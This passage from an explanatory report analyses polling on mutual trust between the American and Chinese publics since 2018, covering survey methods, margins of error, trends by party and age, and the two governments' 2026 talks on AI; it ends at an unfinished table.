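# Polling on mutual trust between American and Chinese publics and elites

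## What the polls ask, and the relations they track

Opinion surveys are the main evidence on how far Americans and Chinese trust each other's country. Research organisations have polled Americans about China for decades. They poll people in China about the United States less often and with more difficulty. A few smaller surveys cover foreign-policy experts and AI researchers. The results matter to any leader considering an AI agreement, which here means any understanding between Washington and Beijing, from a joint statement to a treaty with inspections, that limits or coordinates the development or use of artificial intelligence. Such a leader has to defend the agreement at home, and so would like to know whether the public believes the other side will keep its word. Pollsters usually ask whether people like the other country, how dangerous they find it, or what their own government should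 do about it. They seldom ask whether people expect it to keep its word, so readers have to infer trust from the other answers.

### Questions that stand in for trust

Favourability is the share of respondents who say they have a favourable opinion of a country. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, offers four answers, from very favourable to very unfavourable, and adds the two favourable ones together. The question is short and easy to repeat, so it is useful for tracking change over many years. But a respondent's answer may reflect the other country's government, its people, its products or recent news, and the pollster cannot tell which.

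A feeling thermometer is a rating from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), which pollsters report as an average. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that Americans gave China an average of 39 in July 2026, in the annual survey of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation. The scale can show changes that a favourability question does not. Someone who goes from 10 to 30 still dislikes China and would still give Pew an unfavourable answer, but the change raises the thermometer average. The average does not show how widely the answers vary. An average of 39 could mean that nearly everyone answers close to 39, or that half the country answers 10 and the other half 68.

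Other questions ask respondents to choose a label for the other country. Pew asks Americans whether China is a partner, a competitor or an enemy. In a 2025 telephone poll of China, the Chicago Council and the Carter Center, the foundation of former president Jimmy Carter, asked whether the United States is a friend. A label comes closer to trust than a temperature does, since people expect a friend to mean well. But the results depend heavily on the answers offered. Chinese respondents who think of America as a competitor have to say "not a friend", as do those who think of it as an enemy. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that 83% gave that answer. They compare this with a 2020 Eurasia Group Foundation poll, in which only 28% of Chinese respondents held an unfavourable view of the United States, and interpret the difference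 as a sign of decline. Opinion may well have declined, but the 2020 question had a neutral answer, which 33% chose, so the gap between 28% and 83% doesn't measure how far it fell.

Threat ratings measure perceived danger, which depends on power and circumstances as well as intent. In the 2025 poll, 57% of Chinese respondents called a possible conflict with the United States over Taiwan a major threat. A person can give that answer while believing that neither government wants a war. A high threat rating also does not imply opposition to an agreement, because governments have usually negotiated arms control with the countries they feared.

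Pew also asks how much confidence people have in a foreign leader to do the right thing in world affairs. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by trust, but the answer is about one person, and an agreement may have to outlast that person's time in office.

The poll questions closest to a negotiator's problem are about what the other country wants or is trying to do, rather than whether respondents like it. One example is whether China is trying to replace the United States as the leading power. But intentions alone don't determine whether a country will keep an agreement. A government with hostile aims may keep one because it expects inspectors to catch any violation, and a government with harmless aims may break one through carelessness or because a ministry ignored its instructions.

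Questions about policy differ from all of these, and the same person can answer the two kinds in ways that look contradictory. In the poll where 83% of Chinese respondents said the United States is not a friend, 23% wanted Beijing to pursue friendly cooperation with Washington, and another 61% wanted it to cooperate when appropriate and limit American power when appropriate. That means 84% accepted at least some cooperation, so at least 67% of the sample (83 minus 16) accepted it while saying the United States is not a friend. Similarly, 71% said that trade with the United States does more to strengthen China's security than to weaken it, so at least 54% combined that opinion with "not a friend". "When appropriate" is easy to agree to, and nobody asked these respondents about AI. Still, low regard for a country is plainly a poor guide to whether people want their government to deal with it.

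On policy, Kafura found that 57% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China and 40% favoured actively limiting its power. The American question had no mixed option, so comparing the 57% with the Chinese 23% does not show that Americans were more than twice as willing to cooperate.

### Samples, margins and the design effect

A national poll is based on interviews with about a thousand people, and its accuracy depends first on how the pollster found them. Many American surveys use a probability panel, a group of people whom a polling firm recruits at random and surveys repeatedly, usually online. Ipsos, for instance, recruits its KnowledgePanel by writing to randomly chosen postal addresses. Cheaper online polls use panels of volunteers, and pollsters cannot calculate from chance alone how far the volunteers differ from everyone else.

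For the 2025 poll of China, NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, drew up a list of 91,806 random mobile numbers, divided among China's four state-owned networks in proportion to their size. Interviewers from a local firm tried each number up to eight times, and any adult who answered could take part. They completed 1,002 interviews between 25 April and 16 June 2025, about one for every 92 numbers.

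The margin of error is the range around a result that allows for chance in who was sampled, normally at 95% confidence: if a pollster repeated the same survey many times, about 95 in every 100 results would land within that range of the true figure. For a percentage the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(design effect × p × (1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of interviews and p is the share giving a particular answer, written as a fraction. Pollsters usually set p at one half, where p × (1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25, so that the published margin covers the worst case. The figure 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that takes in 95% of chance variation.

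The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design raise a poll's variance above that of a simple random sample. Weighting is the usual cause. Suppose a pollster reaches 80 city dwellers and 20 villagers in a country where each group makes up half the population. To restore the balance, the pollster counts each city dweller as 0.625 of a person and each villager as 2.5. Half the result now depends on 20 people, so one or two unusual villagers can shift it. A standard approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish multiplies the number of interviews by the sum of the squared weights and divides by the square of the weights' sum. Here it gives 100 × 156.25 / 10,000, or about 1.56, so the 100 interviews are only as precise as a simple random sample of 64.

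For the poll of China Kafura and colleagues give a design effect of 1.77, so the sum is

1.96 × √(1.77 × 0.25 / 1,002) ≈ 0.041

or 4.1 percentage points. Without the design effect it would be 3.1. Put another way, the 1,002 interviews carry about as much information as 566 from a simple random sample. A near-twin from the American side makes the contrast clear. For a survey on China policy that the Chicago Council and the Brookings Institution commissioned in the autumn of 2026, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues (2026), in *Survey of American Public Opinion on China*, report 1,022 completed interviews from the Ipsos panel, a design effect of only 1.033 and a margin of 3.1 points. The two samples are almost the same size, and the American one is worth about 989 simple random interviews.

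A poll's published margin of error is too wide for answers that few people give and too narrow for subgroups. The share of Chinese respondents who called the United States a friend, 17%, has a margin of about 3.1 points, which gives a range of roughly 14% to 20%. A group that makes up a quarter of the sample has roughly twice the margin of the whole, which matters when pollsters split Americans by party. Comparisons over time are also less precise, because both polls carry error. If each poll has a margin of 4.1 points, a change has to reach about 5.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

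The formula also covers only chance error. It leaves out errors from people who never answer unknown numbers, from leading questions, and from respondents who give an interviewer a safe answer instead of their real one, which is a particular worry in China. The true uncertainty around a Chinese result is therefore larger than 4.1 points, but nobody can calculate how much larger from the sample size.

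### Relations since 2018

The date of a poll matters as much as its wording, since relations between the two governments have swung sharply. The trade war began on 6 July 2018, when the first Trump administration put tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods and China retaliated the same day. Both sides put tariffs on more goods until they signed a partial settlement, the Phase One deal, in January 2020. By then, Covid-19 had broken out in Wuhan, China. President Donald Trump blamed Beijing for the pandemic, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. In July 2020 each government closed one of the other's consulates.

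President Joe Biden kept the tariffs and raised some of them. He also extended the technology restrictions that had started in May 2019 with limits on sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and tightened the rules a year later. A crisis over Taiwan began in August 2022, when China held large military exercises around the island after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Another crisis followed in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to restore high-level military contacts when they met in California in November 2023.

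Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by April the United States and China had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%. On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, they announced a truce that cut most of those duties for 90 days. They extended it in August, clashed again in October over Chinese export controls on rare earths (metals that electronics and weapons makers need), and agreed to a longer truce when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

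Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026. In May, Trump went to Beijing, where they chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to handle economic disputes. Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, his first trip there in more than a decade (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. By then they had a plan to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and had extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But the contest over technology continued, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese customers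 rent computing power.

Several polls took place during or soon after these events. Fieldwork for the 2025 poll of China began before the Geneva truce and ended a month after it. The Chicago Council's July 2026 survey came about two months after the Beijing summit, and its joint survey with Brookings began on the last day of Xi's visit to Washington.

### What the two governments have said about AI

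Official talks on AI go back to the Biden administration. The two governments promised them at the November 2023 meeting in California and held them in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but issued no joint statement. The American side raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American technology restrictions. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that sentence, which counts as an AI agreement in the loosest sense, though it has no means of verification.

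Under Trump, the subject returned at the Beijing summit of May 2026, where the leaders discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Days before the Washington summit, the two countries' trade negotiators held a round of talks on AI, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as part of their wider consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. They were the first of the second Trump administration, but the Geneva delegations had met more than two years earlier.

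Publicly, though, Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and added that China took the same position. A few hours after that post, Xi stood beside Trump at the White House and called for AI development to stay under human control.

On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the leaders had finished the Washington summit without a formal AI agreement. That night, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two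 sides are negotiating about machines far beyond human ability. The White House said that Xi had accepted the term. China's state news agency announced the same dialogue and channel in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but called the technology AI throughout.

Both governments have confirmed the dialogue and the channel, which makes them the firmest items in the record since Lima. It is less certain what they will do. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent described some of the agenda in a speech on 10 November. It includes how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced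 Models* (2026).

Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen differ. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he also said that no "major military operation" would begin without a human being involved, which would leave many smaller decisions to machines. Trump told NBC that the leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he spoke against strong regulation of AI.

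The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military AI agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. This is consistent with what Bessent described but does not confirm it, so American statements are the only evidence for the military rule until Beijing publishes something similar. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how the rule would work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

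## American public views of China since 2018

American opinion of China fell steeply after 2018, reached its low in 2023 or 2024 depending on the question, and has improved since, although most Americans still view the country unfavourably. The share who told the polling company Gallup that they had a favourable opinion of China fell from 53% in February 2018 to 15% in February 2023, the lowest since Gallup began asking in 1979, and had risen to 34% by February 2026. The Pew Research Center's figures are lower but follow much the same path. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) reports favourable shares of 38% for 2018, 14% for 2023 and 27% for March 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share who call China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024 and was 28% in January 2026.

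The Chicago Council's measures were also at their worst in 2024. Kafura reports an average thermometer rating of 26 that year and 39 in July 2026. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that support for friendly cooperation with China, as opposed to limiting its power, rose from 40% in 2024 to 53% in July 2025. It reached 57% a year later. The latest poll, conducted online, began the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026), 28% called China an enemy, 32% unfriendly, 17% friendly and 4% an ally.

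| Measure | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, Gallup | 53 | 33 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 29 | 34 (Feb) | Gallup |
| Favourable, Pew telephone polls | 38 | 27 (spring), 22 (summer) | – | – | – | – | – | Silver and Clancy |
| Favourable, Pew online panel | – | 19 | 21 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 27 (Mar) | Silver and Clancy |
| China is an enemy, Pew | – | – | 34 | 38 | 42 | 33 | 28 (Jan) | Silver and Clancy |
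| China is the greatest enemy, Gallup | 11 | 22 | 45 | 50 | 41 | – | – | Gallup |
| Thermometer average, Chicago Council | – | – | – | – | 26 | 35 (Oct) | 39 (Jul) | Chicago Council on Global Affairs; Kafura |
| Prefer cooperation, Chicago Council | – | – | – | – | 40 | 53 (Jul) | 57 (Jul) | Chicago Council on Global Affairs; Kafura |
| China is an enemy, YouGov | – | – | – | – | – | – | 28 (Nov) | YouGov |

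All figures except the thermometer averages are percentages, and a dash marks a year without a figure. For 2024, the table uses a thermometer average of 26, as in Kafura's 2026 analysis and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *American Views of China Hit All-Time Low* (2024), but the Council's 2025 report gives 24.

The overall recovery is too large to be due to chance. Gallup interviews about a thousand people each February, so its five-point rise between 2025 and 2026 is close to what chance alone could produce, but its 19-point rise since 2023 is far larger. Pew interviewed about 3,500 people in each of its last two spring surveys, so its six-point rise in a single year is unlikely to be due to chance.

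### How opinion fell

More than half of the 38-point drop in Gallup's favourability figure for China between 2018 and 2023 came before Covid-19 had spread widely in the United States. The figure fell from 53% in 2018 to 41% in February 2019 and 33% in the first half of February 2020. Pew's telephone polls also recorded a 12-point drop between the spring of 2018 and the spring of 2019. Gallup's figure fell another 13 points in the first year of the pandemic.

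Opinions became more intense as well as more negative. In 2018, 13% of Americans told Gallup they had a very unfavourable opinion of China. In 2023, 45% did, more than the 39% whose opinion was "mostly unfavourable".

The share of Americans naming China as their country's greatest enemy in Gallup's polls rose even more sharply, from 11% in 2018 to 50% in 2023. Each respondent names only one country, however, so China's share depends partly on which other countries are in the news. The share naming North Korea fell from 51% in 2018 to 12% in 2020, which raised the combined share for all other answers. Similar shifts may explain part of China's drop to 41% in 2024, when mentions of Iran rose from 2% to 9% and mentions of the United States itself from 1% to 5%. In Pew's surveys, which ask about China without ranking it against other countries, the share calling it an enemy rose that year from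 38% to 42%.

The share of Americans calling China an enemy in Pew's surveys fell from 35% in January 2022 to 25% in March, around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and was back up to 38% a year later. The March figure was the lowest in the series, even though favourability that spring was only 16%, close to its own lowest point. In January 2026, 28% called China an enemy, well below the 2024 peak but above the March 2022 low.

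### Why the levels differ

In 2018 the share of Americans with a favourable view of China was 15 points higher in Gallup's poll than in Pew's, although both organisations interviewed by telephone and asked similar questions. Part of the gap arises because 14% of Pew's sample gave no opinion, compared with 2% of Gallup's. Among people who did give an opinion, 54% were favourable in Gallup's poll and 44% in Pew's, a gap of 10 points. Timing may explain some of the rest, since Gallup asked in early February and Pew in the spring, as the tariff dispute was building. Small differences in wording and in the preceding questions can also shift answers by several points.

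Pew's change of polling method makes its trend harder to interpret. Pew polled Americans about China by telephone until the summer of 2020 and has since used its American Trends Panel, a probability panel whose members answer online. In early 2020 it used both methods. By telephone, 27% of respondents viewed China favourably and 66% unfavourably. Online, the figures were 19% and 79%. People tend to give milder answers to an interviewer than they do online, and they decline to answer more often. In these polls, 7% gave no opinion by telephone and 2% online. Some of the eight-point gap in favourable views may also reflect chance, or a rapid shift in opinion over a few weeks of the pandemic.

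Favourable views of China in Pew's polls fell 24 points, from 38% in 2018 to 14% in 2023, but about a third of that apparent fall comes from the switch from telephone to online polling. Favourability fell 11 points by telephone between 2018 and early 2020 and 5 points online between March 2020 and 2023, for a total of 16. The other 8 points are the gap between the telephone and online results in early 2020. Silver and Clancy keep the two sets of figures in separate columns for this reason. The gap was also 8 points among both Republicans and Democrats, so the switch should not have distorted the difference between the parties much.

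Unlike Gallup and Pew, YouGov selects respondents from an opt-in panel of volunteers. It then tries to make the sample representative, according to YouGov's *How Americans view U.S.-China relations* (2026). Its polls also find far more people without an opinion. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a poll from May, 16% of American citizens had a favourable opinion of Xi Jinping, 44% had an unfavourable one and 40% had neither. When Pew asked in March how much confidence people had in Xi, 17% expressed some or a lot, 71% expressed little or none and 12% gave neither answer. The questions differ, but the positive shares are almost identical while the negative shares are 27 points apart. Comparing only the negative shares would give the impression that Americans' views of Xi had improved in two months.

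Pew in January and YouGov in November both found that 28% of Americans called China an enemy, but the match is a coincidence because the polls offered different answer options. Pew's respondents could instead call China a competitor, and 60% did. YouGov did not offer that option, and its closest alternative to "enemy" was "unfriendly".

### Which parties moved

Supporters of both parties have warmed to China since the low point, though at different times. In Pew's surveys, which count people who lean towards a party as its supporters, Republicans moved at least as much as Democrats in the first year. Between spring 2024 and spring 2025, favourability rose from 9% to 16% among Republicans and from 21% to 26% among Democrats. The share of Republicans who called China an enemy fell from 59% to 45%, more than twice the drop among Democrats. The Pew Research Center conducted the survey for *Negative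 Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans* (2025) in the last week of March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office and just before his largest tariff increases.

The following year, almost all of the change was among Democrats. The share of Democrats with a favourable view of China rose from 26% to 34%, and the share who called it an enemy fell from 22% to 14%. Among Republicans, the favourable share went from 16% to 18% and the "enemy" share from 45% to 44%, changes too small to be meaningful. Since 2023, favourability has risen 16 points among Democrats and 8 among Republicans.

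The Chicago Council found in July 2025 that 66% of Democrats preferred a policy of cooperation with China, up from 47% a year earlier. Support among independents rose from 44% to 56%. Only 33% of Republicans agreed, and the 33-point gap between the parties was the widest since the Council first asked the question in 2006.

Democratic support also fell for restrictions that many Democrats had backed under Biden. In a year, the share of Democrats who supported banning sales of sensitive high-tech products to China fell from 78% to 56%, and the share who supported limiting the number of Chinese students fell from 32% to 17%. Republican support for the technology ban held at 83%. In 2025, 68% of all Americans still supported the ban, even though the public favoured cooperation in general.

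By July 2026 Republicans were split over whether to cooperate with China or limit its power. MAGA Republicans, the pollsters' term for those who say they support Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, made up 61% of Republicans in the Council's survey. Kafura found that 63% of them wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred cooperation. The share of all Republicans who preferred cooperation was therefore at most about 45%, and probably not much less, because few people skip the question. That would be a rise of around ten points in a year. Democrats were much less divided, with 72% of liberal Democrats and 64% of moderate and conservative ones supporting cooperation in the same survey.

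Trump's most loyal supporters were the most resistant to cooperation with China, even though he was courting Xi. He had told them for most of a decade that China was cheating them, and the July survey came only two months after the Beijing summit.

Republican views of China have changed more on thermometers than on favourability questions. In the Council's surveys, the Republican average rose from 20 in 2024 to 31 in 2026, while the Democratic average rose from 29 to 45 and the Independent average from 27 to 42. A Pew survey from September 2026 helps to explain the difference between the two measures. Pew asked each of its 5,193 respondents to rate four countries from a list of 18, and 1,168 rated China, according to *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy, 2026). Republicans gave China an average of 29 and Democrats 43, according to *皮尤调查：美国民众对华观感回暖，年轻人更正面* (凤凰网,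 2026), a report on the news site of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television. The share of Republicans who gave China a zero fell from 37% in 2021 to 19%, while the share who gave it more than 50 rose only from 5% to 10%. Many Republicans have moved from strong to milder dislike of China, which does not change Pew's favourable share.

### Age

Younger Americans view China more favourably than older ones do. In Pew's March 2026 survey, 34% of adults under 50 had a favourable opinion, compared with 19% of those aged 50 and over. 凤凰网 notes that under-50s have rated their warmth towards China about ten degrees higher than older Americans have throughout the past decade, and that both groups have warmed since 2021.

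The age gap on policy, however, opened very recently. Jin and Kafura (2026), in *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China*, divide the Chicago Council's respondents into four generations: Boomers (born 1946–64), Generation X (1965–80), Millennials (1981–96) and Generation Z (1997–2013, adults only).

| Generation | China's rise is a critical threat, 2020 | Same, 2025 | Prefer cooperation, 2024 | Same, 2025 | China is a rival or adversary, March 2026 |
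|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boomers | 42% | 62% | 38% | 48% | 69% |
| Generation X | 36% | 56% | 40% | 48% | 64% |
| Millennials | 33% | 43% | 42% | 58% | 49% |
| Generation Z | 50% | 34% | 38% | 59% | 43% |

In 2024, support for cooperation with China differed by no more than four percentage points across the four generations. Over the next year it rose by 21 points in Generation Z, 16 among Millennials and 8 to 10 in the older generations, which put the two younger generations at least ten points ahead. The change was too quick to be the result of older people dying and younger ones reaching voting age, so it reflects young adults changing their minds and could reverse.

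Jin and Kafura point out that Generation Z is the only generation less worried about China than before the pandemic. However, the adults of Generation Z were at most 23 years old in January 2020, and a national sample contains few people of that age, so the 50% has a wide margin of error. The comparison is also weaker because the 2025 group included people who had been too young to take part in 2020. The figures for the older generations are more reliable, and all three were still well above their 2020 levels.

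Some of the gap between young and old reflects a lack of opinion among young people rather than a liking for China. In March 2026, only 28% of Generation Z called China an ally or partner, compared with 22% of Millennials and 17% of Boomers. Another 27% of Generation Z and 28% of Millennials did not know how to describe the relationship. A crisis or a persuasive politician could move these undecided respondents in either direction.

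Views of China differ more by age among Republicans than among Democrats. In Pew's January 2026 survey, 55% of Republicans aged 50 and over called China an enemy, compared with 32% of younger Republicans. Among Democrats, 18% of the older group and 10% of the younger group did. Younger Republicans were still more likely than older Democrats to call China an enemy, so party matters more than age.

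### Confidence in Xi

Americans think less of China's leader, Xi Jinping, than of China. The share who told Pew that they had some or a lot of confidence in him to do the right thing in world affairs rose from 8% in 2023 to 9% in 2024, 13% in 2025 and 17% in March 2026. The share with little or no confidence in him fell from 77% in 2023 to 71% in March 2026. Democrats and younger adults had more confidence in him than Republicans and older adults did, as they do in China generally.

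Of the questions pollsters have repeated every year, this one comes closest to asking whether Americans trust their negotiating partner, and it gets the lowest share of positive answers. Pew asked it before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, so the answers cannot show whether three further meetings between the leaders have changed Americans' views.

Many Americans also doubt Trump's judgment on China. In the same survey, 39% were confident that he could make good decisions about China policy, down from 45% in August 2025. The parties were much further apart on this than in their views of China itself. Among Republicans, 71% were confident in him, compared with 11% of Democrats, who are more willing to cooperate with China.

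### What Americans want from China policy

The most recent evidence on what Americans want from China policy comes from a joint Chicago Council and Brookings survey conducted from 25 September to 5 October 2026. Kafura and colleagues report that 1,022 of the 1,536 participants completed it. Brookings' *How do Americans see China?* (2026) presents the full findings, and EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026) summarises them.

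Americans of both parties considered avoiding a military conflict with China a very important goal, but they differed on cooperation. A majority of Democrats said that working with China on shared challenges such as climate change and arms control was also very important, while Republicans put more weight on keeping the United States stronger than China.

When the Chicago Council asked about similar goals in July 2025, 62% of Americans said that avoiding a military conflict was very important, including 71% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Keeping America's technological edge came next, at 58%, and was the top priority for Republicans, at 68%. Working with China on issues of common concern was very important to 66% of Democrats but only 23% of Republicans. An American leader could therefore present an agreement with China to both parties as a way to prevent war, but would persuade few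 Republicans by calling it cooperation.

The parties also differ on how much Chinese power they would accept. In the 2026 survey, Republicans were uncomfortable with China equalling or overtaking the United States. EconoTimes reports that Democrats were split on whether they could accept China as an equal. Democrats tended to see China as already a technologically advanced equal, whereas Republicans saw it as a manufacturing powerhouse that was less powerful overall than the United States. Most respondents believed that China wants to replace the United States as the dominant power.

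Americans dislike China's government but still consider it capable. Asked about the sources of China's global influence, 88% of respondents named technology and innovation, 86% economic strength, 84% military strength, 76% economic aid and 58% culture. Respondents also credited the Chinese system with promoting innovation and growth and educating its citizens well.

Supporters of both US parties had a negative view of the Chinese Communist Party and government, and a favourable view of the Chinese people. Gallup and Pew ask only about "China", so the favourability figures in the table above combine the two. A rise in favourability could therefore overstate how much more Americans trust the Chinese government, which would have to keep any agreement.

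An experiment by the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, shows that the distinction can change people's answers. Its researchers randomly assigned respondents to read one of two versions of a fictitious news article about intellectual property theft, one blaming "China" and the other "the Chinese government". Among those who read the version about the government, 28% then viewed Chinese immigrants very favourably, about twice the share in the other group (Committee of 100, *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washington's tough approach*, 2026). The experiment measured attitudes to immigrants, so it does not show how much Gallup's or Pew's results would change if their questions named the government.

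### How far opinion has recovered

American opinion of China, as measured by Gallup, is back to where it was just before the pandemic. In February 2026, 34% of Americans had a favourable opinion, compared with 33% in February 2020, and 24% had a very unfavourable opinion in both months. The favourable share is still far below the 53% of 2018, but that was the highest since early 1989, when 72% of Americans had a favourable opinion of China a few months before the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Gallup's figure moved between 33% and 50% from August 1989 to 2017, and the latest reading is near the bottom of that range.

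The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' thermometer, which measures how warmly Americans feel towards China, gives a similar result. China's rating averaged 44 between 1978 and March 2018, according to the Council's *American Views of China Remain at Record Lows*, and the lowest rating in that period was 39, in 2013. By July 2026 the average had risen 13 points in two years, but only to 39, the same as the 2013 low.

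Pew's thermometer rating of China fell from 42 in 2018 to 28 in 2021, then recovered 9 of those 14 points to reach 37 in September 2026. The share of Americans with warm feelings is nearly back to its 2018 level, at 19% compared with 22%, but the share with cold feelings is still 8 points higher, at 54% compared with 46%.

The labels Americans choose for China have changed more than their thermometer ratings of it. In July 2018, Gallup asked Americans whether China was an ally, friendly, unfriendly or an enemy, and 55% said ally or friendly while 12% said enemy. YouGov offered much the same choice in November 2026, and 21% said ally or friendly while 28% said enemy. The two pollsters asked the question differently, and about 19% of YouGov's respondents had no opinion, compared with 2% of Gallup's. Even among people who chose a label, though, the share choosing ally or friendly fell from more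 than half to about a quarter.

In July 2025, 53% of Americans preferred cooperation with China, the first majority since 2019. The figure has risen since, but Kafura notes that it is still lower than in the 2010s. Support for sending US troops if China invaded Taiwan has fallen from 52% in 2021 to 38%. But Americans have also become more wary of trade with China. The share who said it did more to strengthen national security than to weaken it fell from 64% in 2019 to 47% in 2025.

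Americans' fear of China has eased less than their dislike of it. The share who see China's rise as a critical threat fell from 58% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, and the share who see its territorial ambitions as a critical threat fell from 52% in 2022 to 41% in 2026. Gallup found that the share who considered China's military power a critical threat was 41% in 2016 and 63% in 2024.

The recovery has also left the parties much further apart. In Pew's 2018 telephone poll, 40% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of China. In its 2026 online poll, the figures were 34% and 18%. Adding the eight-point gap between the two methods in early 2020 gives about 42% for Democrats and 26% for Republicans. This correction is rough, since it assumes the gap has not changed in six years. If it is about right, Democrats view China as favourably as they did before the trade war, and nearly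 all of the remaining decline since 2018 is among Republicans.

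## Chinese public views of the United States since 2018

Chinese opinion of the United States worsened sharply between 2019 and 2020 and has stayed negative on balance, though one series of surveys shows a partial recovery in 2025. The evidence comes from half a dozen sets of surveys, most covering one to four years, each with its own sample, question and scale. No organisation has asked people in China the same question throughout the period since 2018, as Gallup and Pew have asked Americans.

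### Who polls in China

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has surveyed Chinese adults online every year since 2023. It sets quotas for gender, age, region, and urban or rural residence, and stops accepting people from a group once its quota is full. CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024) reports that 5,646 people took part in April 2024, of whom 2,662 remained after the quotas and quality checks. Respondents rated their impressions of listed countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable), with 3 for neither. The latest round, reported in CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), had 2,000 respondents.

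The Carter Center has changed its polling method almost every time. In 2021 it surveyed just under 3,400 people online with the Canadian company RIWI (Kuo, 2021, *How do Chinese people view the United States?*). In September 2024 it worked with Emory University and the survey company Dynata, using a sample that included no one over 54 (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, 2025, *Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations*). Its 2025 poll with the Chicago Council was conducted by telephone and asked whether each of a list of countries and other parties was "a friend to China or not" (NORC, 2025, *2025 Chicago Council Survey*). Since July 2025 the Carter Center and Emory have also run a twice-yearly survey, China Pulse, on a Chinese company's panel. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026), published in March 2026, reports results from that survey.

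The China Data Lab at the University of California San Diego has the longest series. Its *China from the Ground Up* lists 21 waves between 2019 and 2025, each with about 1,000 urban internet users. The samples use quotas for education as well as age, gender and location. Many waves had a special subject, such as trust in environmental data, so not all 21 necessarily measured opinion of the United States.

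The Eurasia Group Foundation, a non-profit organisation in New York, polled people in China and several other countries each year from 2019 to 2022. It asked, "Do you have a favorable or unfavorable opinion of the US?" and offered five answers, including a neutral one. The 2020 round, reported in Hannah and Gray's *Global Views of American Democracy* (2020), used an online sample of about 730 people in China from the survey company Qualtrics. The political scientists Adam Liu, Xiaojun Li and Songying Fang also used Qualtrics for surveys before the 2020 American election and after Biden's inauguration. They had 2,083 respondents, according to the Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions' *How Do the Chinese People View the “West”?*.

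The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, has run an annual survey for even longer. *Over 80 percent of Chinese respondents confident* (Xin, 2024) presents the 19th round, an online survey of 2,000 people aged 18 to 69 in 16 cities. The published results do not include a favourability question. On the nearest question, about which of China's relationships with other countries matters most, 53% chose the United States, almost exactly as many as chose Russia. This is weak evidence that respondents like the United States, since people may consider a relationship important because it is dangerous.

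| Series | Sample | Question | Results |
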